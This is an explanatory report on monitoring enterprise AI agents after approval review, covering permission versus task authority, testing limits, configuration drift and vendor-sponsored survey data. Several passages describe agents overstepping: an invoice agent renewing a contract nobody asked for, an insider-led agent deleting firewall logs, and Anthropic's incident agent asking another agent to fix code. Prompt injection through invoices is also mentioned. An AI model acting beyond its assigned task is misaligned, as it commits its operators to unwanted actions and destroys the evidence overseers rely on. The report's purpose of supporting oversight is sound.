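# Monitoring AI agents after they are approved for use

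## AI agents in a company, and the two points at which they are checked

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. A chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier for a person to send or discard, while an agent with access to the mailbox can send the reply itself, look up the supplier's account and pay what the company owes. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model and the software that equips it with tools for "discretionary actions", and says such systems can run with little or no human oversight. NIST limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. Those agents are also the focus here, because switching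 off an agent does not reverse a payment it has already made.

Companies already use agents in ordinary operations. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran in January 2026. Agents automated tasks at 67% of the organisations, retrieved data or did research at 52%, and wrote code at 50%. The figures are rough because the survey was small, but they show agents at work in core systems.

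A company can check an agent at two points. Before anyone uses the agent, an approval review covers its purpose, the data it will reach, its tools and its permissions. Once the agent is in use, monitoring after approval (also called post-deployment monitoring) involves collecting and assessing evidence of what it does. Comparing agents with people and ordinary software, which companies already know how to supervise, helps explain why a company might need both checks.

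### An employee, a program and an agent

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide published in August for heads of security, compares three ways of processing the same invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices odd details, and either proceeds or asks someone. Conventional software applies rules its developers wrote in advance, quickly and in the same way each time, and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which of its tools to use, and adapts when information is missing. It works at the speed of software with some of a person's discretion, and OpenAI worries that it may continue where an employee or a conventional program would have stopped.

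Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) explain in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that an engineer can read a conventional program's code and list the places where it makes requests of other systems, but cannot list an agent's actions in advance. The model chooses each action and its details, such as the recipient, amount or record, only when it acts. An instance of an agent may also exist for only a single task, whereas a staff account lasts for years and a server program runs for months.

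Oswal and Cadeddu work at Aurite AI, which builds control software for agents, and they acknowledge that their paper offers design reasoning and no measured results. Their diagnosis is in line with wider opinion, though. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the replies to NIST's request and report wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

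### What an agent consists of

The language model in an agent interprets instructions and selects actions, but on its own it can only produce text. Its instructions include the company's standing description of the agent's job and limits, and the particular task given by a person or another system. Its tools are functions of other systems, such as searching a mailbox, looking up a purchase order or making a payment. Each request an agent makes to another system is a tool call. The other system usually requires proof that the request comes from someone with access, so the agent needs credentials (keys, passwords or tokens).

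The software that connects all this is the harness. It gives the model its instructions and the material to work on, such as an invoice. The model returns text that names a tool and the details of the call. The harness makes the call and gives the result to the model, which selects the next step. This repeats until the task is finished. A run is everything the agent reads, writes and does from the start of a task to its end. OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the rest of the computer; isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and the controls around it.

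The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes two further parts. These are external data sources and memory, meaning material the agent keeps from earlier work. Both feed text to the model. Text from outside can carry planted instructions, and an invoice agent reads documents from strangers all day.

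The last part is the log, the record that software keeps of a run. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy chief information security officer at the AI company Anthropic, describes what Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, records. For each tool call, Cowork can send the customer's security team the name of the tool, the server behind it, the details of the request, whether it succeeded, how long it took, the user's identity and the session. OpenAI's list of the minimum to collect also includes the task, any approvals the action required, and the material effect. Without the task, a reader may be able to tell from an entry that the agent paid a certain vendor a certain sum, but not whether anyone wanted that payment.

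A company can also write policies for its agents. A policy is a rule about which actions an agent may take and under what conditions, written so that software can apply it. For example, "Pay vendors on this list, up to this amount, without asking" becomes a policy once someone writes it in a form that the payment system can evaluate.

### The invoice agent

OpenAI's guide describes a hypothetical company whose agent processes approved invoices. OpenAI recommends that the agent start with a token that ties the task to the agent's running software and to the person or system that initiated the task. The agent then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a particular resource and action. In practice, access controls are often cruder. In *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of heads of security by the identity-software company Okta, 21% of organisations relied on shared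 credentials or on accounts with broad permissions to govern what their agents could reach.

To process an ordinary invoice, the agent might read it and the related emails, look up the purchase order, and make a tool call to the payment system with the vendor's name and the amount. The payment system checks the credential, confirms that the vendor is on its list and the amount is under the limit, and pays. The harness writes the call and its result to the log.

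Then the agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which may stall invoice processing. It infers that renewing the subscription supports its task and attempts the payment, using the same tool and credential as before. The vendor may well be on the list and the amount under the limit, so each component lets the payment through. But a renewal is a new contract with legal consequences, and nobody had asked the agent to enter into contracts. OpenAI expects that an employee would have recognised the new commitment and taken it to someone with the authority to make it, and that conventional software would have stopped because it had no matching rule. Employees also sign things they should not, but most companies have long experience of telling staff who may sign what, and far less of setting such limits for software that can improvise.

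Permission is what an agent's credentials and the settings of the systems it uses allow, and authorisation is what its task covers. OpenAI draws the same distinction when it writes that "a runtime credential is not task authority". People confuse the two partly because security engineers often also use "authorisation" for the technical check on a credential. In the example, the agent had permission to pay for the renewal but no authorisation to do so.

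More detailed permissions narrow the gap but don't close it. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a network rule letting an agent reach the payments system doesn't settle which payments it may make, and that this usually depends on details of the request, such as the recipient and the amount. A company that checks these details will stop many bad payments. The renewal is a harder case because its details may be in order. The problem is its purpose, and an ordinary payment request may not have a field for that. The company could add a rule that sends any new commitment to a person, which is roughly what OpenAI proposes, but the software applying the rule must then be able to tell a new commitment from a routine bill.

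In the invoice case the agent oversteps through its own inference, but a person can also lead an agent to overstep. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that has broad rights to change files on the company's machines so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, even though the insider is not one of the IT staff with special rights. The unauthorised clean-up also destroys evidence that an investigator would have needed.

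### Before use and after

The invoice agent goes through approval review before it handles its first invoice. Clinton describes the review at Anthropic as four questions: what content the agent takes in that an attacker could have written or altered, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how much harm follows if it goes wrong, and what the security team will be able to observe. For the invoice agent, the answers would show that it reads documents from outside the company, that it can spend money, and that the worst outcome depends on the payment limit and on what else its credentials give it access to. The fourth question concerns the later check, since it lets the reviewer find out before the agent starts whether anyone will be able to watch it.

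Monitoring begins with the first real invoice and continues for as long as the agent is in use. A judge, either a person or a piece of software, can receive the evidence after the payment has gone out or between the tool call and its effect. Someone can still prevent the payment only in the second case. The agencies recommend that operators monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, and not only its inputs and outputs. Monitoring provides the first opportunity to catch the mistake in the renewal. The reviewers could examine the vendor list, the limit and the credentials, but not the renewal, because the agent had not yet proposed it.

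A similar case occurred in practice at Anthropic, which built an agent to help its engineers when a production system fails. The agent could read production logs, open channels and post messages in Slack, and draft a report afterwards. Clinton's team reviewed the agent using the four questions and was comfortable with the answers: it took in no outside content, it could not edit or delete anything, and at worst some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted channel. In November 2025 Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of the fault before the responsible engineer had arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, to fix the fault.

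The agent had permission to send that message, but repairing the fault went beyond its assigned work of running the incident process. A person reviewed the code before it reached production, and staff who read the logs afterwards could follow how the agent had arrived at the idea. Anthropic liked the result and made this kind of exchange between agents a regular part of its incident response. This is a single case, reported by the company that sells the model, but it complicates the lesson of the invoice agent by showing that an action outside the task can be welcome. Somebody has to review such an action and decide whether it is, and Anthropic's staff could do so because they had the log.

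### Agents that nobody approved

Many agents are used without first passing through the review that the timeline so far assumes. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see the agents they had, but 82% said that their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said that this had happened more than once. Such agents most often turned up in internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms where staff can build their own assistants (47%).

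The survey collected 418 responses online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding unknown agents, commissioned and paid for it and helped write the questions. The press release is headlined with the claim that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, but the survey measured how many had found any over a year, and a single forgotten script would count. Another department may also have approved an agent that the security team did not know about. Okta, which also has products to sell, found less confidence among heads of security. Of those it surveyed, 47% believed that they could identify all the agents in their environment, and 45% believed that they could authorise what individual agents do.

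Even allowing for the sponsors' interest, there are clear reasons why agents slip past review. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that anyone who can call a model through a programming interface can create an agent, so a control that covers only reported agents misses the ones nobody reports. Clinton also blames slow or negative reviews, because staff who cannot get approval connect the agent anyway. Monitoring often cannot catch what the review missed, because it needs logs and a way to attribute them, and Clinton says the agents that staff connect on their own typically come with no telemetry and no off switch. The agencies advise keeping a register of approved agents and periodically comparing it with the agents that are actually running.

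Even if the company knows about the invoice agent, has reviewed it properly, and keeps good logs, the agent can still propose a payment that its credentials allow but its task does not cover. The open questions are which problems approval review leaves to monitoring and whether monitoring can resolve them.

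## What approval review settles, and how it goes out of date

An approval review judges, at a particular time, whether a described configuration of an agent is acceptable for a stated purpose. The configuration consists of the model version, the instructions, the tools, the data the agent can reach, the permissions its credentials carry, and the owner, who is accountable for it. For the invoice agent, this might be a particular release of a model with two pages of instructions, a mailbox search, a purchase-order lookup and a payment tool. Its credential would allow payments only to listed vendors and up to a set limit, and a named manager in accounts would own it. If the team later swaps the model or adds a tool for changing vendors' bank details, the agent keeps the same name in the company's records, but the reviewers have not assessed the new configuration.

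An agent's permissions can depend on where staff use it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that an agent run in ChatGPT can use the user's own connection to an app, if the app supports it. In Slack, the same agent generally relies on a shared connection or one its builder set up, because Slack cannot pause the run to authenticate each user. A reviewer who tested the agent only in ChatGPT would misjudge what it can reach from Slack.

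Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a more formal description called an operational envelope. It lists the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and how much independence the agent has. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a suspicious transaction, file a report or pass the case to a person. It may not approve a loan, and it must never tell a customer that it has filed a report about them. A run complies only if every step does. Software can easily check that the agent never called the loan-approval tool, but checking that nothing it wrote revealed a report requires interpreting text.

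### From registration to sign-off

A full review starts with registration, when someone records that the agent exists, what it is for and who owns it. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic AI and the Looming Board-Level Security Crisis* recommends a live register that also covers each agent's access to data. Oswal and Cadeddu doubt that a register can rely on people to fill it in. They argue that people will either skip any manual step required before an agent acts, or find it so slow that they run the agent outside the controls. They would instead look for mismatches between the code that creates agents, the deployments that run them and the credentials that systems have issued. Code for an agent that was never deployed is harmless, but software that is running with a credential and doesn't appear in any known code needs an explanation.

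Risk classification decides how much scrutiny the agent gets. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a classification tree built by Rafael Cavalcanti, chief data officer of the Brazilian bank Bradesco. Its three questions are whether the use touches personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person has to stay involved. The answers determine a risk level and the controls that go with it. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight combinations, few enough for the bank to settle the controls in advance instead of negotiating them with each team.

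None of those three questions directly covers what the agent can do, though the one about human involvement comes close. In *Static AI Policy Is No Longer Enough*, Sydney Scott of the business-software company Workday contrasts a payroll assistant that answers questions about policy with one that can change an employee's bank details. Both handle personal data and may run live, but a mistake by the second can send someone's salary to a stranger. A tree for agents probably needs a branch for actions that are hard to undo.

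Testing comes next. Scott suggests trying the agent on realistic cases to check whether it recognises sensitive data, respects access rules, asks a person when it should, and refuses requests to break a rule. Someone then signs off on the agent. In the survey behind SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), the chief information officer or chief technology officer did so in 54.5% of cases, and the chief information security officer or chief security officer in 15.8%. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells software for controlling agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

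SecureWorld gives the larger figure as a share of deployments and the smaller one as a share of organisations, but both match whole numbers of respondents (110 and 32 out of 202), so both are most likely shares of organisations. SecureWorld concludes that security leaders are largely absent from the decision. This is slightly overstated, since 67.8% of respondents said that a security or governance review had directly delayed or stopped a deployment, and a security team can do that without having final approval. Still, based on these figures, the executive who approves an agent often seems to be the one responsible for delivering it. That executive may not have much control either. In an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in early 2026, reported by CIO Dive, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said that they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully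 control.

Approval usually comes with conditions, such as a payment limit, a list of actions that need a person's agreement, or a date for the next review. Companies seem to neglect the condition for what happens when the work ends. Roughly 30% of the agent pilots in the Cequence survey had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. SecureWorld writes that most of these had real credentials that nobody cleaned up. Cequence says "many" in its own release, and neither gives a count, so the size of the problem is unclear. An approval with an expiry date, after which the credentials stop working, would deal with it with little effort.

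### Why an approval cannot vouch for later behaviour

A company could carry out all of these steps well and still not know how its agent will behave in three months. The review covers one configuration and a sample of situations. In use, the agent chooses its actions in response to documents and messages that no reviewer has read, while its model, tools, permissions and data change. Scott concludes that a launch checklist can show that an agent was ready on day one but cannot prove that it still behaves as intended on day 100.

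Workday and most of the other companies that make this argument have an interest in it, because they sell the controls that are supposed to take over after launch. The argument is still largely right. But reviewers can widen the sample, limit what the agent can do, and review it again when something changes. The value of an approval depends on how well each of these works.

### How far testing reaches

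The obvious way to widen the sample is simulation, in which software generates many test cases, instead of the few written by hand, and runs the agent through them before it does real work. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank where this helped. The agent screened new customers for links to money laundering. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated tests then traced the misses to a misconfigured rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank, not its supplier, would have been liable for the missed matches.

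Their main study measured the quality of such tests by comparing four ways of getting a language model to write test scenarios. It did not examine agents in use at companies. The method they favour gives the model an ontology, a structured description of an industry's terms, roles and regulations. For every regulation, the model should write at least one scenario in which the agent must apply the rule and one in which it must spot a violation, plus cases just above and below any numerical threshold. Of the other three methods, one gives the model only the agent's role and industry, one gives it a grid of invented users and situations, and one gives it loose extracts from the same ontology.

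The researchers generated 1,800 scenarios, in suites of 30, for financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States and banking and insurance in Vietnam. They checked the suites against 125 regulatory requirements taken from primary sources. Suites that used the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for the grid of invented users. The plain prompt covered about 41% and the loose extracts about 45%. Neither differed significantly from the ontology after statistical correction.

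The researchers also planted 25 faults in the instructions of test agents. For example, one fault gave a Vietnamese banking agent a limit of 30 days instead of the correct 10. The test suites caught between 40% and 57% of the faults, and the ontology suites caught the fewest. That ranking did not hold generally. When two other language models wrote the scenarios, the ontology suites caught about 51% and 56%.

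The best suites left about half of the requirements untested, and around half of the planted faults went undetected. Larger suites would presumably do better, since 30 scenarios had to cover 25 requirements as well as business calculations and attacks. The exact figures may be unreliable. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged all the results and had written a third of the scenarios, and the same author designed both the ontology and the checklist. Tuan also founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. But these biases would tend to make the method look better, and the paper reports plainly where it did not perform best.

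Tuan and Sanyal propose certifying agents based on test results. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios would be approved, one between 80% and 95% would need a person's decision, and software would block anything lower. No agent in the pilot reached 95%. The certificate would also require tests that cover 95% of the applicable regulations, about twice the coverage of their best test suites. The blocking software is a proposed design, and Tuan and Sanyal call the thresholds illustrative because nobody has calibrated them against real incidents.

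An agent can pass every scenario in a test suite and still have a substantial failure rate. If a suite's 30 scenarios were a random sample of the agent's future work, an agent that fails on 9.5% of that work would still pass all 30 about one time in twenty, since 0.905 to the 30th power is roughly 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Test suites also aren't random samples of future work, because they contain only the scenarios that their writers, human or AI, thought to include.

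Long tasks make the problem worse, because a reviewer may test individual steps while the company depends on whole runs. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* reports a calculation that Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), presented at the company's 2026 conference. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time may finish a long task without error only 35% of the time. This holds for a task of about 1,050 steps if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The 35% is a calculated figure, although the headline presents it as a measured rate of reliability, and agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes. The calculation still shows how an agent with a tiny error rate in testing can often go wrong in use.

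### Limiting what the agent can do

However many tests a reviewer runs, they cannot include next month's invoices, one of which may contain instructions that an attacker has hidden for the agent to find. This technique, called prompt injection, ranks first in the security organisation OWASP's list of risks to language-model applications, according to AWS's migration and modernisation blog. Problems can also arise without an attacker. Oswal and Cadeddu write that an agent "will attempt things nobody anticipated" and that this is what agents are for.

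A reviewer can limit the damage an agent might do without predicting its behavior. OpenAI's workspace agents, for example, let administrators decide which apps and actions are available. If the invoice agent's credential works only for listed vendors and payments under $10,000, a hidden instruction to send $50,000 to an unknown account will fail even if the model follows it. Limits like these are the most useful thing an approval can settle, and they work even if the tests were poor.

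Even with a limit of $10,000 a payment, an agent that makes 40 payments a day could misdirect $400,000 before anyone looks at the day's log. A daily total would reduce that amount, but it would also stop legitimate work on a busy day. The limit also has to be somewhere the agent cannot affect. *Reimagine 2026*, the AWS report that Markovic covers, advises setting security limits outside the agent, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". A limit in the payment system still holds if the model ignores an instruction such as "never pay more than $10,000".

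Any practical limit will allow some unexpected actions. Oswal and Cadeddu built a system that refuses any type of action that no policy covers and records the attempt, so that an operator can decide whether to allow that type of action in future. Such a system would stop the invoice agent from opening a new bank account, for example, but it might not stop the software renewal, because paying a listed vendor is a type of action the company has already allowed.

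An agent can also get things done through others. Anthropic's incident-response agent had permissions as narrow as its reviewers believed, but the reviewers had not counted what it could obtain by asking another agent. To assess the worst case for an agent that can send messages, a reviewer has to include the permissions of any person or agent that might act on them.

Many companies do not limit their agents' access as tightly as they could. In the Cequence survey, 32.7% of respondents said their agents receive only the access their tasks require. Another 38.1% give agents broad standing access and review it periodically, and nearly 11% give an agent all the permissions of the person who deployed it. Yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Randolph Barr, Cequence's head of security, thinks this confidence comes from having a policy and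 a workflow that people follow, and is justified only if whoever creates the agent sets its access correctly.

### When the approved agent changes

Some changes to an agent are deliberate and easy to see. Scott says a new prompt, model, data source or tool should trigger another review, because otherwise leaders may be "governing an older version of the system". The incident agent at Anthropic, in which only the model had changed, shows why a new model should trigger a review.

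Tuan and Sanyal would make the trigger automatic. Their certificate carries a cryptographic signature tied to the agent's code, model version and ontology version, so a change to any of them voids the certificate. It also expires after a set period. Automatic voiding is stricter than asking teams to report changes, and it removes any argument about whether a change was big enough to matter. But as they describe it, the signature does not cover settings in other systems. If someone in finance raised the agent's payment limit, the certificate would apparently remain valid, even though the worst possible loss would be larger.

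Other changes come from suppliers. AWS gives the example of an approved meeting tool that gains an AI feature in a routine update. The company's purchasing department could not have reviewed the feature, because it did not exist when the contract was signed. Oswal and Cadeddu worry that an attacker could replace a component of an agent's software. Systems that check identity, apply policies and keep records would all keep working correctly, even though the agent was no longer what the company thought it was. Oswal and Cadeddu have built tools to detect this but have not yet connected them to the part of their system that handles live requests. AWS has announced a service called Assurance which, according to TecnoAndroid, tracks an agent's configuration and continuously checks that it complies with the rules. A company could at least use such tracking to learn when a new review is due.

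A review triggered by configuration changes cannot help when the configuration stays the same and the work changes. Scott uses "drift" for an agent that slowly moves away from what the company approved because the data, process or environment around it has changed. Suppose the invoice agent's company starts buying from abroad, and invoices arrive in currencies and formats that the tests never included. Nobody has edited the configuration, so no review is triggered. A scheduled review might eventually catch the problem, but catching it sooner requires somebody to look at what the agent is now handling.

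### Slow reviews and autonomy in stages

Every trigger also creates work for reviewers. If a team adjusts its agent weekly and each adjustment voids the approval, the agent will either spend much of its time waiting for approval or run without it. *Reimagine 2026* suggests that some companies already have a similar problem. AWS based the report on confidential interviews, conducted over nine months, with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries. Markovic reports that a number of these organisations still applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. The report describes policy in that situation as "pushing it underground".

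Interviews with executives can show that this happens and why, but not how often. These executives were describing teams that had avoided them, so they are not well placed to count the cases, and AWS benefits when companies adopt AI faster. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Oswal and Cadeddu predicted it from the design of agents. Some companies may have no review at all. A survey of European businesses by Strand Partners, which AWS commissioned and *Reimagine 2026* cites, found that more than half used AI but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly.

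An agent that can move money deserves a long review, so shortening every review would be a poor answer. A classification tree like Bradesco's lets a company spend more time on riskier agents. Re-review might then require only an automated rerun of the tests when the wording of a low-risk agent's instructions changes, but a human review when an agent gets a new payment tool.

The other way to relieve the pressure is to rely less on the first approval. AWS advises companies to begin with a human approving the agent's actions, to expand its autonomy only once it has proved reliable, and to keep the option of narrowing it again. Tuan and Sanyal's levels of independence give a possible sequence. At first, a person must approve each action the agent suggests, and at the next level only its plans. The agent then acts within limits and asks when it is unsure, and finally acts alone and reports afterwards.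 Each level would require more tests and a higher pass mark. Continuum, an AWS service for fixing weaknesses in code, follows a simpler version of this pattern. According to The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security*, it starts in a learning mode where people sign off its work. As their confidence grows, they can let it apply defined fixes on its own.

When an agent is approved in stages, the first reviewers decide only whether it is safe enough to make suggestions, so they do not have to vouch for behaviour they have not seen. Later decisions rest on how it has done with real work, provided that the people approving its actions read them. If the invoice agent has proposed 300 payments and a careful clerk has found nothing wrong with any of them, the company has decent grounds for thinking that fewer than one in a hundred similar payments would be bad. To make that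 estimate, it needs a record of the proposals and the clerk's decisions. If the model changes, the old record becomes weaker evidence about the new agent, and the count may have to start again.

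## Why security leaders call monitoring after approval unsolved

Joe Sullivan, a former chief security officer of Facebook, Uber and Cloudflare, expects checks before use to miss some problems. "In security, we always assume prevention will fail," he says in CSO Online's *Runtime* (2026), so he considers detection and monitoring equally important. He likens agents to teenagers, with "all the access and none of the judgment". Boards and chief executives are asking what AI their company is running and what it is doing, and Sullivan thinks heads of security must be able to answer.

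Security leaders often lack the data they need to monitor agents. Hanah-Marie Darley, co-founder of the agent-security company Geordie AI, told CSO Online that supervision has the same aims for agents as for staff, but that companies need new ways to find out what agents do. Companies rely mostly on logs, and some agent platforms do not keep any.

Heads of security report mixed progress. In CSO Online's *CISOs tackle the AI visibility gap* (2026), Dale Hoak of the software firm RegScale says he spent about six months adapting his existing tools and buying others. He now feels he has the gaps covered but is still wary of what he might not see. Aaron Momin of the consultancy Synechron estimates that traditional tools, such as web filters and software that stops data leaks, could provide 80% or 90% of what he needs. Tal Hornstein of Cast & Crew, which provides payroll and production software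 to the entertainment industry, is looking at newer products but says they are "not fully mature yet". He does not think heads of security can hold up AI adoption in the meantime. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes a similar dilemma, in which security leaders try to restrain over-privileged agents while keeping them useful.

Mrityunjay Gautam, head of security at the grocery-delivery company Instacart, doubts that the usual security methods for software will work for AI agents. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat* (2026), he points out that a security team normally starts by listing a program's components, but the team can learn little from that list about an agent that can act on someone's behalf. He would treat the agent as a potential insider threat, like an employee who might misuse legitimate access.

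Hoak's experience suggests that a determined team can make substantial progress, so "unsolved" may be too strong for some companies. The general claim depends on four premises: companies do not know about all their agents, logs often do not show whether an action was taken by an agent or by the person whose credentials it uses, nobody has defined authorised behaviour for each task, and no one is clearly responsible for responding when an agent goes wrong. Most of the evidence for these premises comes from surveys.

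### Where the survey figures come from

The Cloud Security Alliance ran three of the most useful surveys, and their figures are easy to confuse. Token Security paid for the survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unknown agents. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 8% of organisations have agents that never exceed their intended permissions. That survey was conducted in September and November 2025 and sponsored by Zenity, which sells security software for agents.

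A third figure is that only 16% of organisations monitor their agents continuously. Airlock Digital's *Your AI Agents Are Approved. That's Not the Same as Governed* credits it to "the CSA survey", and adds that about 60% check daily or weekly and 17% only after something breaks. The 16% almost certainly comes from the Token Security survey. The post also cites that survey's finding that 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year, which it attributes to a survey by the Alliance, and the survey's summary, Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), puts periodic monitoring at 59%. The Zenity survey has an unrelated 16%, the share of respondents who were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

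The third survey concerns identity. Aembit, which sells identity and access software for agents, paid for it. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the full results, some of which appeared earlier through Help Net Security.

Two larger surveys appear in news reports that do not name a sponsor. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, October 2026) covers a survey of IT and security decision-makers and quotes an executive of Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of business managers by the research firm Vanson Bourne and quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy.

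| Survey | Respondents | Who paid | Selected finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | 82% discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance, September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity | 8% said agents never exceed their intended permissions |
| Baron, January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | Aembit | 32% could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's |
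| Okta, completed June 2026 | 306 heads of security and other security executives | Okta | 46% were confident that they could centrally control what agents access |
| Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Not stated | 84% claimed visibility; 49% could see and audit every action |
| Pogorelec | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Not stated | 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI |

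Each known sponsor sells a remedy for the problem its survey found. Token Security's survey found undiscovered agents, and Aembit's found agents borrowing identities. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published another survey in February, this time with the identity company Strata, and presented it with the message that agents are spreading faster than "identity and security frameworks can adapt". The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data in the Token Security, Zenity and Aembit surveys, but the sponsors helped write the questions. This gave the sponsors a say in which problems the surveys covered, though it does not make the answers false.

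The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked them against logs. In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% in the Token Security survey a few months later. With over 400 respondents in each survey, the gap of 18 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences in wording or in the kinds of respondents could explain it. In the Token Security survey, every respondent who reported an incident also reported a material effect on the business, such as exposed data or disrupted operations. Perhaps every incident did damage, but respondents may also have forgotten harmless incidents or not counted them.

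Respondents can also mean quite different things by "visibility." The 84% in the survey of 1,100 claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, while the 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. A security team may know that the invoice agent uses the payment system without having a record of each payment. At least 35% of respondents claimed the first kind of visibility but lacked the second. This gap is a good reason to be suspicious of any survey that asks about visibility only in general terms.

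Okta describes its 45% figure in two ways. In the summary, it is the share of executives confident that they can authorise what individual agents do. Later in the report, it is the share who can authorise individual tool calls "using context and intent clues", which is a much more advanced ability. Fewer than 30% strongly agreed with any of the three statements about their agents. Okta's national comparisons are even weaker evidence. It reports that 74% of US respondents struggle with a lack of visibility, compared with 48% overall, but only about 43 of the 306 executives were in the United States.

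The Vanson Bourne result is the broadest and provides the least evidence about monitoring. The 87% figure comes from a single question that combined approval, monitoring and control, so a manager who only wanted quicker approvals could have agreed. 87% also said that AI projects need faster authorisation. The survey covered five categories of AI, including chatbots and predictive analytics, and managers were describing their own teams. It suggests that managers are dissatisfied with how their companies govern AI, but it cannot show that agents are the cause.

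### Agents missing from the inventory

David Baum, whose company Roval sells software for governing agents, explains in TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap* why a company's existing lists tend to miss agents. A server list will not include an agent that runs as a scheduled function inside a supplier's service. An application list counts that service once, even if it contains ten separate AI features, each with its own way of reaching data. A user directory includes the account whose credentials an agent borrows, but does not show that software is using the account's permissions 200 times an hour.

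Baum also describes how such agents arise. A developer builds one as a side project, gives it broad access, and forgets to switch it off when changing jobs. Departments connect agents to outside tools and sometimes to systems that other departments control. Suppliers add agents, often switched on by default, to products the company already uses. Nitin Raina, head of security at the consultancy Thoughtworks, told CSO Online that he does not always have a full view of these additions, even though his team asks suppliers how they handle data and AI-related vulnerabilities.

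Other surveys point to incomplete inventories. In the Zenity survey, 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. Many of these answers must be estimates, because organisations cannot count agents they have not found. Forrester's *CISOs Have Plenty Of Work To Do In An AI-Driven Future* reports that 56% of generative AI decision-makers called the uncontrolled spread of agents a current challenge.

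Finding unknown agents can also be a sign that a company searches carefully. The 18% who found none in the Token Security survey may include both the best-organised companies and those that never looked. The 82% figure doesn't show which companies have the worst inventories, but it does show that companies commonly find agents they didn't know about.

The same survey found that 68% were highly confident in their visibility. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats this confidence as misplaced, but it also distinguishes operational visibility from assurance-grade oversight. Operational visibility means having a reasonable sense of what is running, which is enough for everyday management and troubleshooting. Assurance-grade oversight means being confident that every agent, authorised or not, is known and subject to controls. This distinction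 makes the survey answers easier to reconcile, because a team with operational visibility can still come across an unknown agent.

In a survey by the security-software maker Pentera, reported by CSO Online, no head of security claimed to have full visibility and no shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval. Two-thirds said their visibility was limited. The second result is more informative, because few careful executives would claim full visibility of anything.

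Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that companies do not need a complete inventory before they start. He said they should begin with the agent that can access the data whose loss would do the most harm, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. This is sensible advice about priorities. Limits on the most valuable systems can also protect against unlisted agents, as long as those agents are subject to the same limits. But checking every request to a payment system does not show the security team what an unknown agent is doing with customers' emails.

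### Whose action the log records

Suppose the invoice agent uses an accounts clerk's login. The payment system records the clerk's name beside every payment, whether the clerk or the agent made it. If the agent instead shares a service account with other programs, an investigator can see that a program made the payment but not which one. Giving the agent its own account avoids both problems.

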